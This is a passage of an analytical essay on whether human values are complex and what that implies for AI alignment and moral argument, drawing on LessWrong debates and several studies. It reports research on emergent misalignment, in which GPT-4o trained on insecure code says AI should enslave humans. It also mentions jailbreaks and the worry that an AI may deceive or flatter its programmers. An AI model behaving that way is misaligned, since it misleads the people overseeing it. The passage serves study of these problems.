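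Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted that a very advanced AI could understand people. But he thought its writers had also expected difficulty with what they called value identification, which means obtaining a function that people can use to judge how good any outcome is. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent.

As evidence, he quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the danger of an incomplete goal with a scene from *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse wants an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, but it floods the room because the goal he gave it leaves out other things he cares about. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

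Barnett didn't expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at a task like that. He thought GPT-4 could already tell people which outcomes were good almost as reliably as an average person, so its successors could serve as an adequate "human value function". One objection was that a safe function must be much better than an average person. Barnett replied that MIRI had not originally set that high a standard. The Outcome Pump story requires all the judgements "you would make", which are ordinary human judgements. In his view, complexity of value implies that an AI has to learn human values, but gives little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

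Yudkowsky replied that complexity matters for an AI's preferences, not for whether it can predict human judgements, a point he later added to the Outcome Pump story. He said complexity makes it harder and more dangerous to get something into those preferences than if a single bit of information were enough. Barnett answered that he had never accused Yudkowsky of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and had said so in the post.

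Barnett accepted another participant's summary of the dispute. In that summary, Yudkowsky holds that human values are a small target, so an AI won't come to care about them by chance. Barnett holds that a very short message, "call GPT and ask it what is good", now points to roughly the right target. Human values may have low conditional Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that they have a short description for anyone who already has a trained language model.

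A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short program, and it doesn't help with alignment. Others thought this was a bad analogy because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI asking for advice and knows little about the decision, whereas developers can build a language model into the system that makes the decision. Stephen McAleese mentioned a similar method already in use, in which developers start a reward model from a trained language model. The reward model should then begin with everything the language model knows.

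Another critic doubted that ordinary morality was the right thing to teach. This critic wanted a powerful AI to have values such as corrigibility and low impact, which humans don't have and which are therefore missing from the training data. Someone replied that people do write about these ideas, and that a language model could use that writing to define them, at least roughly.

Vojta Kovarik took a middle position. He thinks current models do care about people's preferences, and that the challenge is to make powerful AI systems care *robustly*, which means that they don't also care about conflicting things, that they generalise correctly, and that their values don't break down under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make language models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) without adding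 separate filters. This framing is more useful than asking whether a model "really" cares, because researchers can test it.

Barnett seems right that language models made one part of the problem easier. Anyone who expected no usable source of human-like moral judgement until just before superintelligence should have changed their mind. But this is not evidence that human values are simple, since the models' judgements depend on a very large number of learned parameters. It is also weak evidence of how a much more powerful system would act.

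Arbital says that if we are confident in complexity of value, we should be suspicious of an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers "from nowhere", because it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. This advice doesn't fit language models very well, because their moral answers draw on the enormous amount of moral discussion in their training data. Good moral answers alone aren't enough reason to suspect a model of flattery or deception, though there may be other reasons.

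### What models say and what they do

If developers want to use a model's judgements as a guide to human values, those judgements shouldn't depend too much on how someone words a question. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested a version of this by collecting 114,745 disputes from Wikipedia sections about controversies and using a language model to turn each into a pair of prompts. For example, one prompt asks why sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the other asks why they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development.

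A language model then judged whether the two answers expressed compatible views, on a scale from −2 to 2. Gupta and colleagues rescaled the average to a 0–100 scale. A model that refused to answer both prompts got the top score for that pair, and a model that refused only one got the middle score. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest among the ordinary chat models with 68.8, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 68.3. GPT-4 scored 23.8, the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.5, and the base version of GLM-4.5-Air scored lowest with 7.4. Haiku refused 30% of the prompts, which helps explain its score. Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 7%, though nearly a quarter of its responses said there was not enough information.

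These results look bad for the plan of asking GPT what is good, especially since GPT-4 was Barnett's main example. But the prompts instruct the model to explain why it holds a particular view. A model that obeys will write two conflicting essays, as a student in a debating club would, so the results may reflect obedience more than values. A more relevant test would be to describe a sweatshop in different ways and ask the model for a verdict each time. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can score well while prioritising values that many people find undesirable.

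Smart and colleagues quote a 2025 paper that gives a different impression. In it, Mazeika and others report that recent language models have coherent value systems, which fit the axioms of utility theory better as the models become more capable. Perhaps models rank outcomes fairly consistently when asked to choose, but argue for almost anything when told to.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values models state with the advice they give. They assembled 4,941 situations in which a person needs advice. For each one, they had a model first choose whether an adviser should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then had it write a reply to the person, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning. They used another language model to identify the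 values expressed in the replies.

The main measure was a macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the three possible stances. These are the results for four models on the same 500 situations:

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
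| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All four models did better than chance, but not by much, and reasoning made three of them slightly less consistent. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be responsible, because it favours socially acceptable answers.

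The gap is less alarming on another of their measures, the distance between the stated and expressed stances as a share of the maximum possible distance. For GPT-4o's immediate replies on the full set, this was about 0.17. With ten values and two steps between "encourage" and "discourage", the maximum is 20 steps, so the average difference was a little over three steps. A reply that didn't mention a value counted as neutral on that value. A model that endorsed eight values but discussed only the three that mattered most to the person would therefore lose marks for the other five, although a good adviser might do the same.

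The study gives some evidence that asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict its advice. It doesn't show that the model has learned what is right and fails to apply it, and advice in a conversation is text, not action. It also tested mostly small or old models, and neither study covers the most capable systems of autumn 2026.

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, is more relevant to how training affects conduct. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions that weren't about code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave essentially none. The model did not become broadly misaligned when the training requests said the insecure code was for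 a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

Teaching GPT-4o to write insecure code also changed what it said about enslaving people. That should not have happened if the model represented human values as many independent parts, each learned separately. Instead, it seems to have learned something general about what sort of assistant to be. Good conduct might spread in the same way, but a small amount of training can also change far more than the developers intended. The result does not show that human values are simple, because a model can connect many kinds of bad behaviour without having a short and accurate account of what is good.

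### What alignment papers take values to be

Researchers who train AI systems on "human values" rarely say what they mean by the term. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers and collected others from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. After discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they had 94 papers. At least two people read each one and answered a list of questions about it. They found that:

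- 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values
- 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles
- 90% treated values as measurable
- 87% used some form of utility maximisation
- 91% did not say which group of people's values they meant

Only 29 of the papers reported how many people had rated the responses, and the number was usually below 100. One of the four original papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledges that its method aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to any broader notion of human values.

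Smart and colleagues' choice of papers probably affected these figures. All four original papers are about language assistants or learning from human feedback, so it isn't surprising that papers citing them rely on preferences. Smart and colleagues themselves say that utility maximisation is inherent in this kind of training. The figures therefore describe one large branch of alignment research better than the whole field.

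The readers also disagreed often. The paper gives their overall agreement as about 85%, but the average across the 15 questions in its own table is about 70%. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 54% of the time on whether it assumed monism or pluralism about value. The review therefore provides little evidence about how many terminal values researchers in the field believe in.

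Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who trains models to satisfy preferences is committed to monism. That doesn't follow, because a reward model's single score can combine any number of things that people value separately, just as one utility function can include both knowledge and friendship. Researchers do have to assume that some score can represent the trade-offs well enough. That assumption is open to question, but a pluralist can accept it.

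Their criticism of preferences is stronger. A rater's click on the better of two responses records a quick judgement about a piece of text. It may reflect a terminal value, a moral intuition, a liking for confident prose or a wish to finish quickly. A reward model that predicts clicks perfectly would capture all of these together, and it could be very complex without distinguishing the parts the rater would endorse on reflection.

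Some researchers deliberately postpone that question. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and others, who wrote in 2023 that there is "no need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid egregious catastrophes. This is close to the Arbital commenter's position. If people can build a system that avoids disasters and remains open to correction, they can decide later what is valuable for its own sake. But they still have to show that they can build such a system from people's choices between pairs of responses.

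## When "values are complex" ends a discussion too early

Researchers may be able to postpone the question of what is valuable for its own sake, but other people often need at least a rough answer, for example when they decide which moral theory to believe or whether to eat meat. When somebody offers a simple answer, others may reply that values are complex. Critics of this reply can accept that it is true but object that people use it to stop discussion of a question it does not answer.

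Suppose a hedonist says that a painless life full of pleasure is as good as a life can be, and a friend replies that values are complex. If the friend is right, the hedonist has left something out. But the friend hasn't said what, or shown that it would change what the hedonist ought to do, so the hedonist could agree and still not know what to revise.

People make the same argument in politics. In 2020, readers of the economics website Econlib debated its general form, which is that a simple position on a complicated issue must be wrong. One reader complained that opponents of new housing dismiss the case for building as "econ 101" but never give the econ 102 argument. Under a follow-up, *It's Complicated*, another reader pointed out that a complicated issue can have a simple conclusion. A more advanced analysis might overturn the beginner's answer, and a still more advanced one might restore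 it. Similarly, someone could work through hundreds of conflicting ethical intuitions and end up with a theory that fits in a sentence, so a short theory is little evidence that its author overlooked the difficulties.

### Yudkowsky's own warnings

Yudkowsky warned against this kind of remark in two posts from August 2007, three months before he published the Outcome Pump story. *Semantic Stopsigns* describes people who ask what caused the Big Bang, accept "God" as the answer, and don't ask where God came from, as they ordinarily would. He also cautions readers against using "stopsign" as an all-purpose put-down. No word is a stopsign by itself, and a person's failure to ask the obvious next question shows that they are treating it as one.

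When someone says "values are complex", the obvious next question is "in what way?" If they answer that hedonism ignores friendship, and explain why friendship matters apart from the pleasure it brings, they have begun to make an argument.

*Say Not "Complexity"* describes a conversation in which Yudkowsky asked Marcello Herreshoff, who later worked with him on AI, how an AI might discover for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. When Herreshoff said that it would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another, Yudkowsky told him not to say "complexity". A participant in the *Rationality Reading Group* later picked out two reasons from the post: complexity should never be a goal in itself, and the word "doesn't concentrate your probability mass". There are enormously many complex designs with little in common, so knowing that the right one is complex hardly helps in finding it.

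This is consistent with Yudkowsky's thesis about human values, which rules out short hand-written goals but is not meant to identify the right long one. But the warning does apply to anyone who treats the thesis as a theory of what is valuable.

### An argument about eating animals

A 2013 argument on LessWrong shows how the remark works in practice. It began in the comments on *Effective Altruism Through Advertising*, a post about paying for ads that encourage people to become vegetarian. One commenter was not convinced that animal suffering mattered and asked for the strongest arguments that it did. Someone answered that this was like asking why red-haired people's suffering should count as much as black-haired people's. When the sceptic said "I'm a human and I care about humans", someone replied that the sceptic was also a mammal and a physical object, and asked what was special about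 the category of humans.

The sceptic proposed that a creature matters if it could in principle take part in human society. The sceptic's main opponent, who was not a vegetarian but thought vegetarianism morally better, objected that some people are too antisocial for any society, and torturing them is still wrong. The sceptic answered that "in principle" covered such people. The sceptic argued that someone in a coma could have taken part if things had gone slightly differently, whereas a fish could not have even if things had gone very differently. The opponent then asked about friendly aliens who found human company unbearable. The sceptic said that if the aliens were intelligent enough, humans could still trade with them. The opponent replied that torturing them would be wrong even if trade were impossible.

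The opponent preferred criteria that can apply to any creature, above all the capacity to suffer. Using them seemed less likely to repeat the mistake racists make, though the opponent wondered whether it might lead to some other mistake. "Yes: not capturing complexity of value," the sceptic answered, adding that morality isn't like science and that looking for general laws is a bad way to study it.

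The opponent agreed that value is complex but argued that this is a reason to be less confident in every theory, rather than an objection to a particular one, because value could turn out to be more complicated than even a complicated theory allows. Nor does complexity favour the more complicated of two theories, since we can know that value is complex without knowing how it is complex.

The opponent also claimed that when two theories account for the same evidence, the more complicated one will almost always contain more mistakes, just as a detailed map can be wrong in more places. This is less convincing. A detailed map with a few mistakes is often more useful than a sketch. And a theory on which only suffering matters implies that friendship, knowledge and everything else don't matter in themselves, so it may contain as many mistakes as a much longer theory.

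Someone then objected that if you are sure value is complex, you can be sure that a simple theory of it is wrong, whereas a complex theory is only probably wrong. The opponent accepted this for a simple theory presented as the finished truth, but said that people also need first approximations. Storms are complex, but it makes sense to start with a very simple model of a storm, see where its predictions fail and add detail there. If we put arbitrary detail in the first model just because the final one will be detailed, we would learn less from its failures. The opponent had earlier given the example of Newton's physics, which is false but works well for things much larger than atoms and much slower than light.

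The comparison with science is limited. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but ethics, as the sceptic pointed out, has no experiments whose results everyone accepts. The opponent answered that people can experiment on their own judgements, and offered to provide videos of animals in torment. A viewer's reaction to such a video is a moral intuition that might not survive reflection, so it is much weaker evidence than a rain gauge reading. But the sceptic relied on the same kind of evidence, saying when pressed that the extra complication was justified because it better captured the sceptic's own moral intuitions.

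That was a better argument than the appeal to complexity because other people could test it, and the opponent did so with infants. By then the sceptic had restated the criterion as whether a creature was a "potential friend". On this view, hurting a baby is wrong only because the baby is close to being someone who could befriend us or trade with us. The opponent asked what we would feel if we knew everything about babies except that they grow into adults. Presumably we would still sympathise with a baby in pain and have plenty of reason not to torture it. The opponent concluded that caregiving is a moral relationship, as friendship and cooperation are, and that it could extend to animals whose minds resemble an infant's. The sceptic called this a good point and promised to think about it.

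By this stage, it was no longer obvious whose theory was simpler. The opponent suspected that the sceptic had oversimplified by trusting one set of intuitions over the others. Also, "can suffer" and "could be a friend" are both short in English, and nobody knows how to write either as a computer program. So even if complexity were an advantage in a moral theory, it's not clear that the sceptic's theory was more complex.

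Another participant worried about the moral harm a complicated theory could do. Many people want a simple rule because it gives everyone the same protection. If moral standing comes in degrees and depends on many traits, a society might decide that the strong or the clever deserve more of it, much as Aristotle argued that some people were natural slaves. The participant blamed atrocities on errors about who counts at all, and long-lasting injustices such as feudalism on errors about who counts for more. This is a reason to prefer a simple rule in practice, even for someone who thinks the rule misses something, though it doesn't show that value is simple.

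### Saying where a theory is too simple

A blunter version of the remark appeared in the discussion of *Arguments Against Speciesism*, a LessWrong post arguing that species membership alone cannot determine how much a being's suffering matters. The post describes an unbroken chain of mothers and daughters from modern humans back to the ancestor they share with cows, then forward to modern cows. Anyone who cares only about humans has to draw a line between some mother and her daughter. In the comments, the post's author conceded that one could avoid this by caring less as evolutionary distance increases. But there are infinitely many ways to set how steeply concern declines, and the author asked why anyone would bother with something so arbitrary. The reply was "Yes, value is complex. So what?"

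This is a fair response to the complaint about arbitrariness. People can have untidy concerns without being mistaken about what they care about. But the response leaves open whether anyone's concern does decline in this way. The post suggests a test for the version in which concern depends on intelligence. In it, a scientist is going to lower your intelligence temporarily and then torture you. The author would not dread the torture any less because of the lowered intelligence, and most people would probably agree. A defender of the declining scale has to address cases like this.

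Carl Shulman, another commenter, also thought the post had left something out, but he said what it was. He argued that the quantity of an animal's experience may depend on the size of its nervous system. A cow's brain weighs about a third as much as a human's, and a Pekin duck's about 1/214 as much. The world had about 24 billion chickens and 1.3 billion cows. If every animal counts equally, the chickens' welfare matters far more in total. If importance is instead proportional to brain mass, and a chicken's brain weighs as much as a duck's, the chickens count for as much as about 112 million humans and the cows for as much as about 430 million.

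The post's author was not convinced that brain size matters, but agreed that some animals may suffer less intensely than others and added a note to the post. Shulman had objected to a specific part of the theory and given a reason, so the author knew what to reconsider and why.

### What the evidence does for each theory

An example with invented numbers shows how far evidence of complexity can shift someone's beliefs. Suppose you give a simple moral theory a probability of 0.2 and divide the remaining 0.8 equally among 1,000 complex rivals. You then learn something that makes value look complex, so you lower the simple theory to 0.02, and the rivals now share 0.98.

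| | At first | After the evidence | If you became certain that value is complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple theory | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| All 1,000 rivals together | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Each rival | 0.0008 | 0.00098 | 0.001 |

The simple theory has lost nine-tenths of its probability, but each rival's probability has risen by less than 0.0002. The simple theory is still about 20 times as probable as any one of them. Even if you became certain that value is complex, you would have no reason to give any particular rival more than one chance in a thousand.

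The person who said that simple theories are certainly wrong was therefore right that complexity can count heavily against them. The claim that complexity lowers confidence in every theory is wrong, because here it slightly raises confidence in all the complex ones. It would lower confidence in a complex theory only if the evidence suggested that value is more complicated than that theory allows. But the main point against the sceptic still holds, since evidence that value is complex gives very little support to anyone's favourite account of it.

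Evidence about one particular theory can change its probability much more. Suppose your reaction to the next case is 100 times as likely under one specific rival theory as under any other. The probability of that rival then rises from 0.00098 to about 0.09. The thought experiment about babies was an attempt to find evidence of this kind.

The example assumes that the rival complex theories start out equally probable, which is unrealistic. Someone who already had good reasons for one of them might have given it a probability of 0.4, and the evidence would then raise it to 0.49. But evidence that shows only that value is complex multiplies the probability of every complex theory by the same amount, 1.225, so it can't change their ranking. A person needs other reasons to prefer one complex theory to another.

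### Whether simple theories are "too neat"

In March 2016, a member of the *Rationality Reading Group* who wrote as Gram_Stone criticised a broader version of the remark, which Gram_Stone attributed to unnamed people. They say that simple moral theories are "too neat" to be useful in moral philosophy, and that the field needs theories that account for human messiness.

Gram_Stone's main objection was that ending the discussion at "values are complex" rules out a whole way of investigating the subject. People sometimes fail to do what they really want, which looks like a flaw in them rather than something a moral theory has to reproduce. It could therefore be useful to study an imaginary decision-maker without the flaw. Gram_Stone thought sceptics should welcome this too, because if the assumptions behind it are confused, working out their consequences gives sceptics a chance to discredit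 them.

Another member, SquirrelInHell, said that the people Gram_Stone had in mind were making exactly the mistake described in *Say Not "Complexity"*. A third participant disagreed and distinguished two claims. One is that a task needs complexity, so adding enough complexity will accomplish it. The other is that no simple model will do, so any model that works will turn out to be complex. *Say Not "Complexity"* criticises the first claim, but the second can guide a search if there is good reason to believe it and if overly simple answers keep tempting people. The participant thought human values met both conditions, because they are the product of millions of years of accidents and because many clever people have looked for simple answers and found nothing good enough.

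The accidents explain why people have so many drives, but that alone is no reason to think their terminal values are complex. The failure of clever people is better evidence, but it depends on what counts as failure, since hedonists think some of those people succeeded.

SquirrelInHell answered that finding the specific error in a simple theory is usually more valuable than dismissing the theory for being simple, because what you learn from the error will help you find the right theory. The third participant replied that someone just starting out might avoid a lot of wasted effort by skipping very simple theories, but would miss the answer if it happened to be simple.

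SquirrelInHell then noticed that the claim under discussion had changed. The original claim was that simple theories are too neat to be useful, but the third participant was now defending the claim that they cannot account for all of human values. The participant admitted changing it, but said this was an attempt to be charitable, because it was obviously wrong that no simple theory could be useful in ethics.

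A theory can leave out some human values and still be very useful, so showing that it is incomplete does not show that it is of little use. In conversation, people express both objections as "that's too simple", which makes it easy to defend the first and then act as if they had established the second.

SquirrelInHell eventually wrote that the two had come to agree that people may use the rule "simple doesn't work" where they have good grounds for confidence in it, but that the rule is dangerous without such grounds and is not a method for finding solutions. Gram_Stone thought that neither the simple approach nor the complex one was obviously wrong and that both should continue.

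### Four conclusions people draw

People use "values are complex" to support at least four conclusions, and it supports some of them much better than others.

The claim that human values are complex works best against a final, hand-written goal, which is the kind of goal Arbital's version of the thesis is about. It is a direct objection to giving an AI the single goal of making people happy, though the objector still needs evidence for it. To argue that the result would be worthless and not just disappointing, the objector also needs the claim that values are fragile. Complexity is not an objection to a short instruction to find out what people want and help them get it.

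Even if human values are complex, a simple theory of them may still be a good approximation. To show that it is a bad one, a critic has to find cases where people would actually use the theory and be misled, and then offer something better. In the argument about animals, the sceptic distrusted anyone who claimed to have useful moral rules that never fail in strange cases, because sufficiently powerful rules like that would solve the problem of building a friendly AI. That may be true, but people don't need such rules to decide what to eat. A simple rule could be good advice for a person even if it would be a terrible goal for an AI, because a person can ignore the rule when it recommends something monstrous, while an AI that does nothing but maximise it cannot.

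Even people who feel strongly about complexity sometimes allow for this. One LessWrong contributor wanted ethicists to accept, as a foundational conclusion of their field, that human values are a messy product of evolution, and to stop trying to work out which simple theory is true. But the same contributor granted that some simple sets of rules perform better than others as idealisations. (Someone replied that mainstream ethicists had never assumed values to be simple in the first place.)

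The remark that values are complex gives almost no support to a person's own complex theory. As the sceptic's opponent put it, the remark shows that such a theory is possible but doesn't make it probable. Each complication needs its own evidence. Caution is also needed because a theory with many parts is easy to adjust in one's own favour. *Arguments Against Speciesism* says that surprisingly many people decide there is nothing intrinsically wrong with torturing babies once the subject is the steak they are planning to eat. Someone who wants to add an exception to a general rule can ask whether they would still want it if it worked against their interests. If they wouldn't, the exception may still be right, but their intuition about it is weaker evidence.

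The last conclusion, that alignment is hard, requires further premises about learning. When a researcher proposes to train an AI on human judgements, "values are complex" is, if anything, a reason to try the proposal. An objector has to say which distinction the judgements will fail to settle, or why the system would end up pursuing something else. The opposite remark, that language models already understand human values, can also end a discussion too early, because it leaves the same questions open.

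### When a standing objection saves time

Still, if many simple proposals share a fault, as Yudkowsky thought the simple goals people kept bringing him did, it is reasonable to have a standard reply ready instead of examining each one from the beginning. A patent examiner can reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without finding the part that will make it stop, because the conservation of energy guarantees that it will stop.

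A standard reply based on the complexity of value will be wrong more often than one based on the conservation of energy. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many ways, whereas the case for the complexity of value rests on failed attempts to find a short description of human values and on intuitions that some careful people don't share. Anyone who gives the reply should therefore at least identify the fault it is meant to catch.

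A critic can quickly check whether a proposal has the usual fault of telling a powerful AI to maximise one good thing and ignoring the rest. Suppose a critic receives 200 proposals, and each would take five hours to examine properly. Examining them all would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year. Checking each for the usual fault might take ten minutes, or about 33 hours in total. If 190 have the fault, the critic can reply to those with an explanation and an example, and spend another 50 hours examining the other ten. Replying "values are complex" to all 200 would be faster, but the critic would dismiss the ten without finding out whether they were any good.

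*Morality Values and Trade Offs*, a more recent LessWrong essay, advises people to accept that human values are broad and hard to grasp, and says that conversations that deny this "usually aren't worth having". The essay's goal is moral thinking that helps people with practical matters, such as making compromises and writing good laws. The advice is sensible for that purpose, since a committee drafting a housing law doesn't have to refute hedonism first.

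The advice is worse for someone who wants to know whether values are complex. If they are not, a hedonist who has thought hard about friendship and freedom is among the people most likely to explain why, and anyone who always followed the advice would never hear the explanation. The word "usually" allows for such a conversation, which is probably worth having at least once with someone who knows the standard objections.

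Bringing up complexity can also help a discussion along if it is done as a question. In one online exchange, someone suspected that disagreements about negative utilitarianism were largely about how much weight to give theoretical simplicity. They asked a defender of the view whether this was so, and whether the defender had changed their mind about how simple value is. The defender had changed their mind in one respect. They now saw that people may explicitly defend even tastes and hobbies as valuable for their own sake, and not only things like health, friendship and pleasure. But the defender still didn't think that anything had independent positive value. The two continued to disagree, but the person who asked now knew which part of the defender's view had changed.
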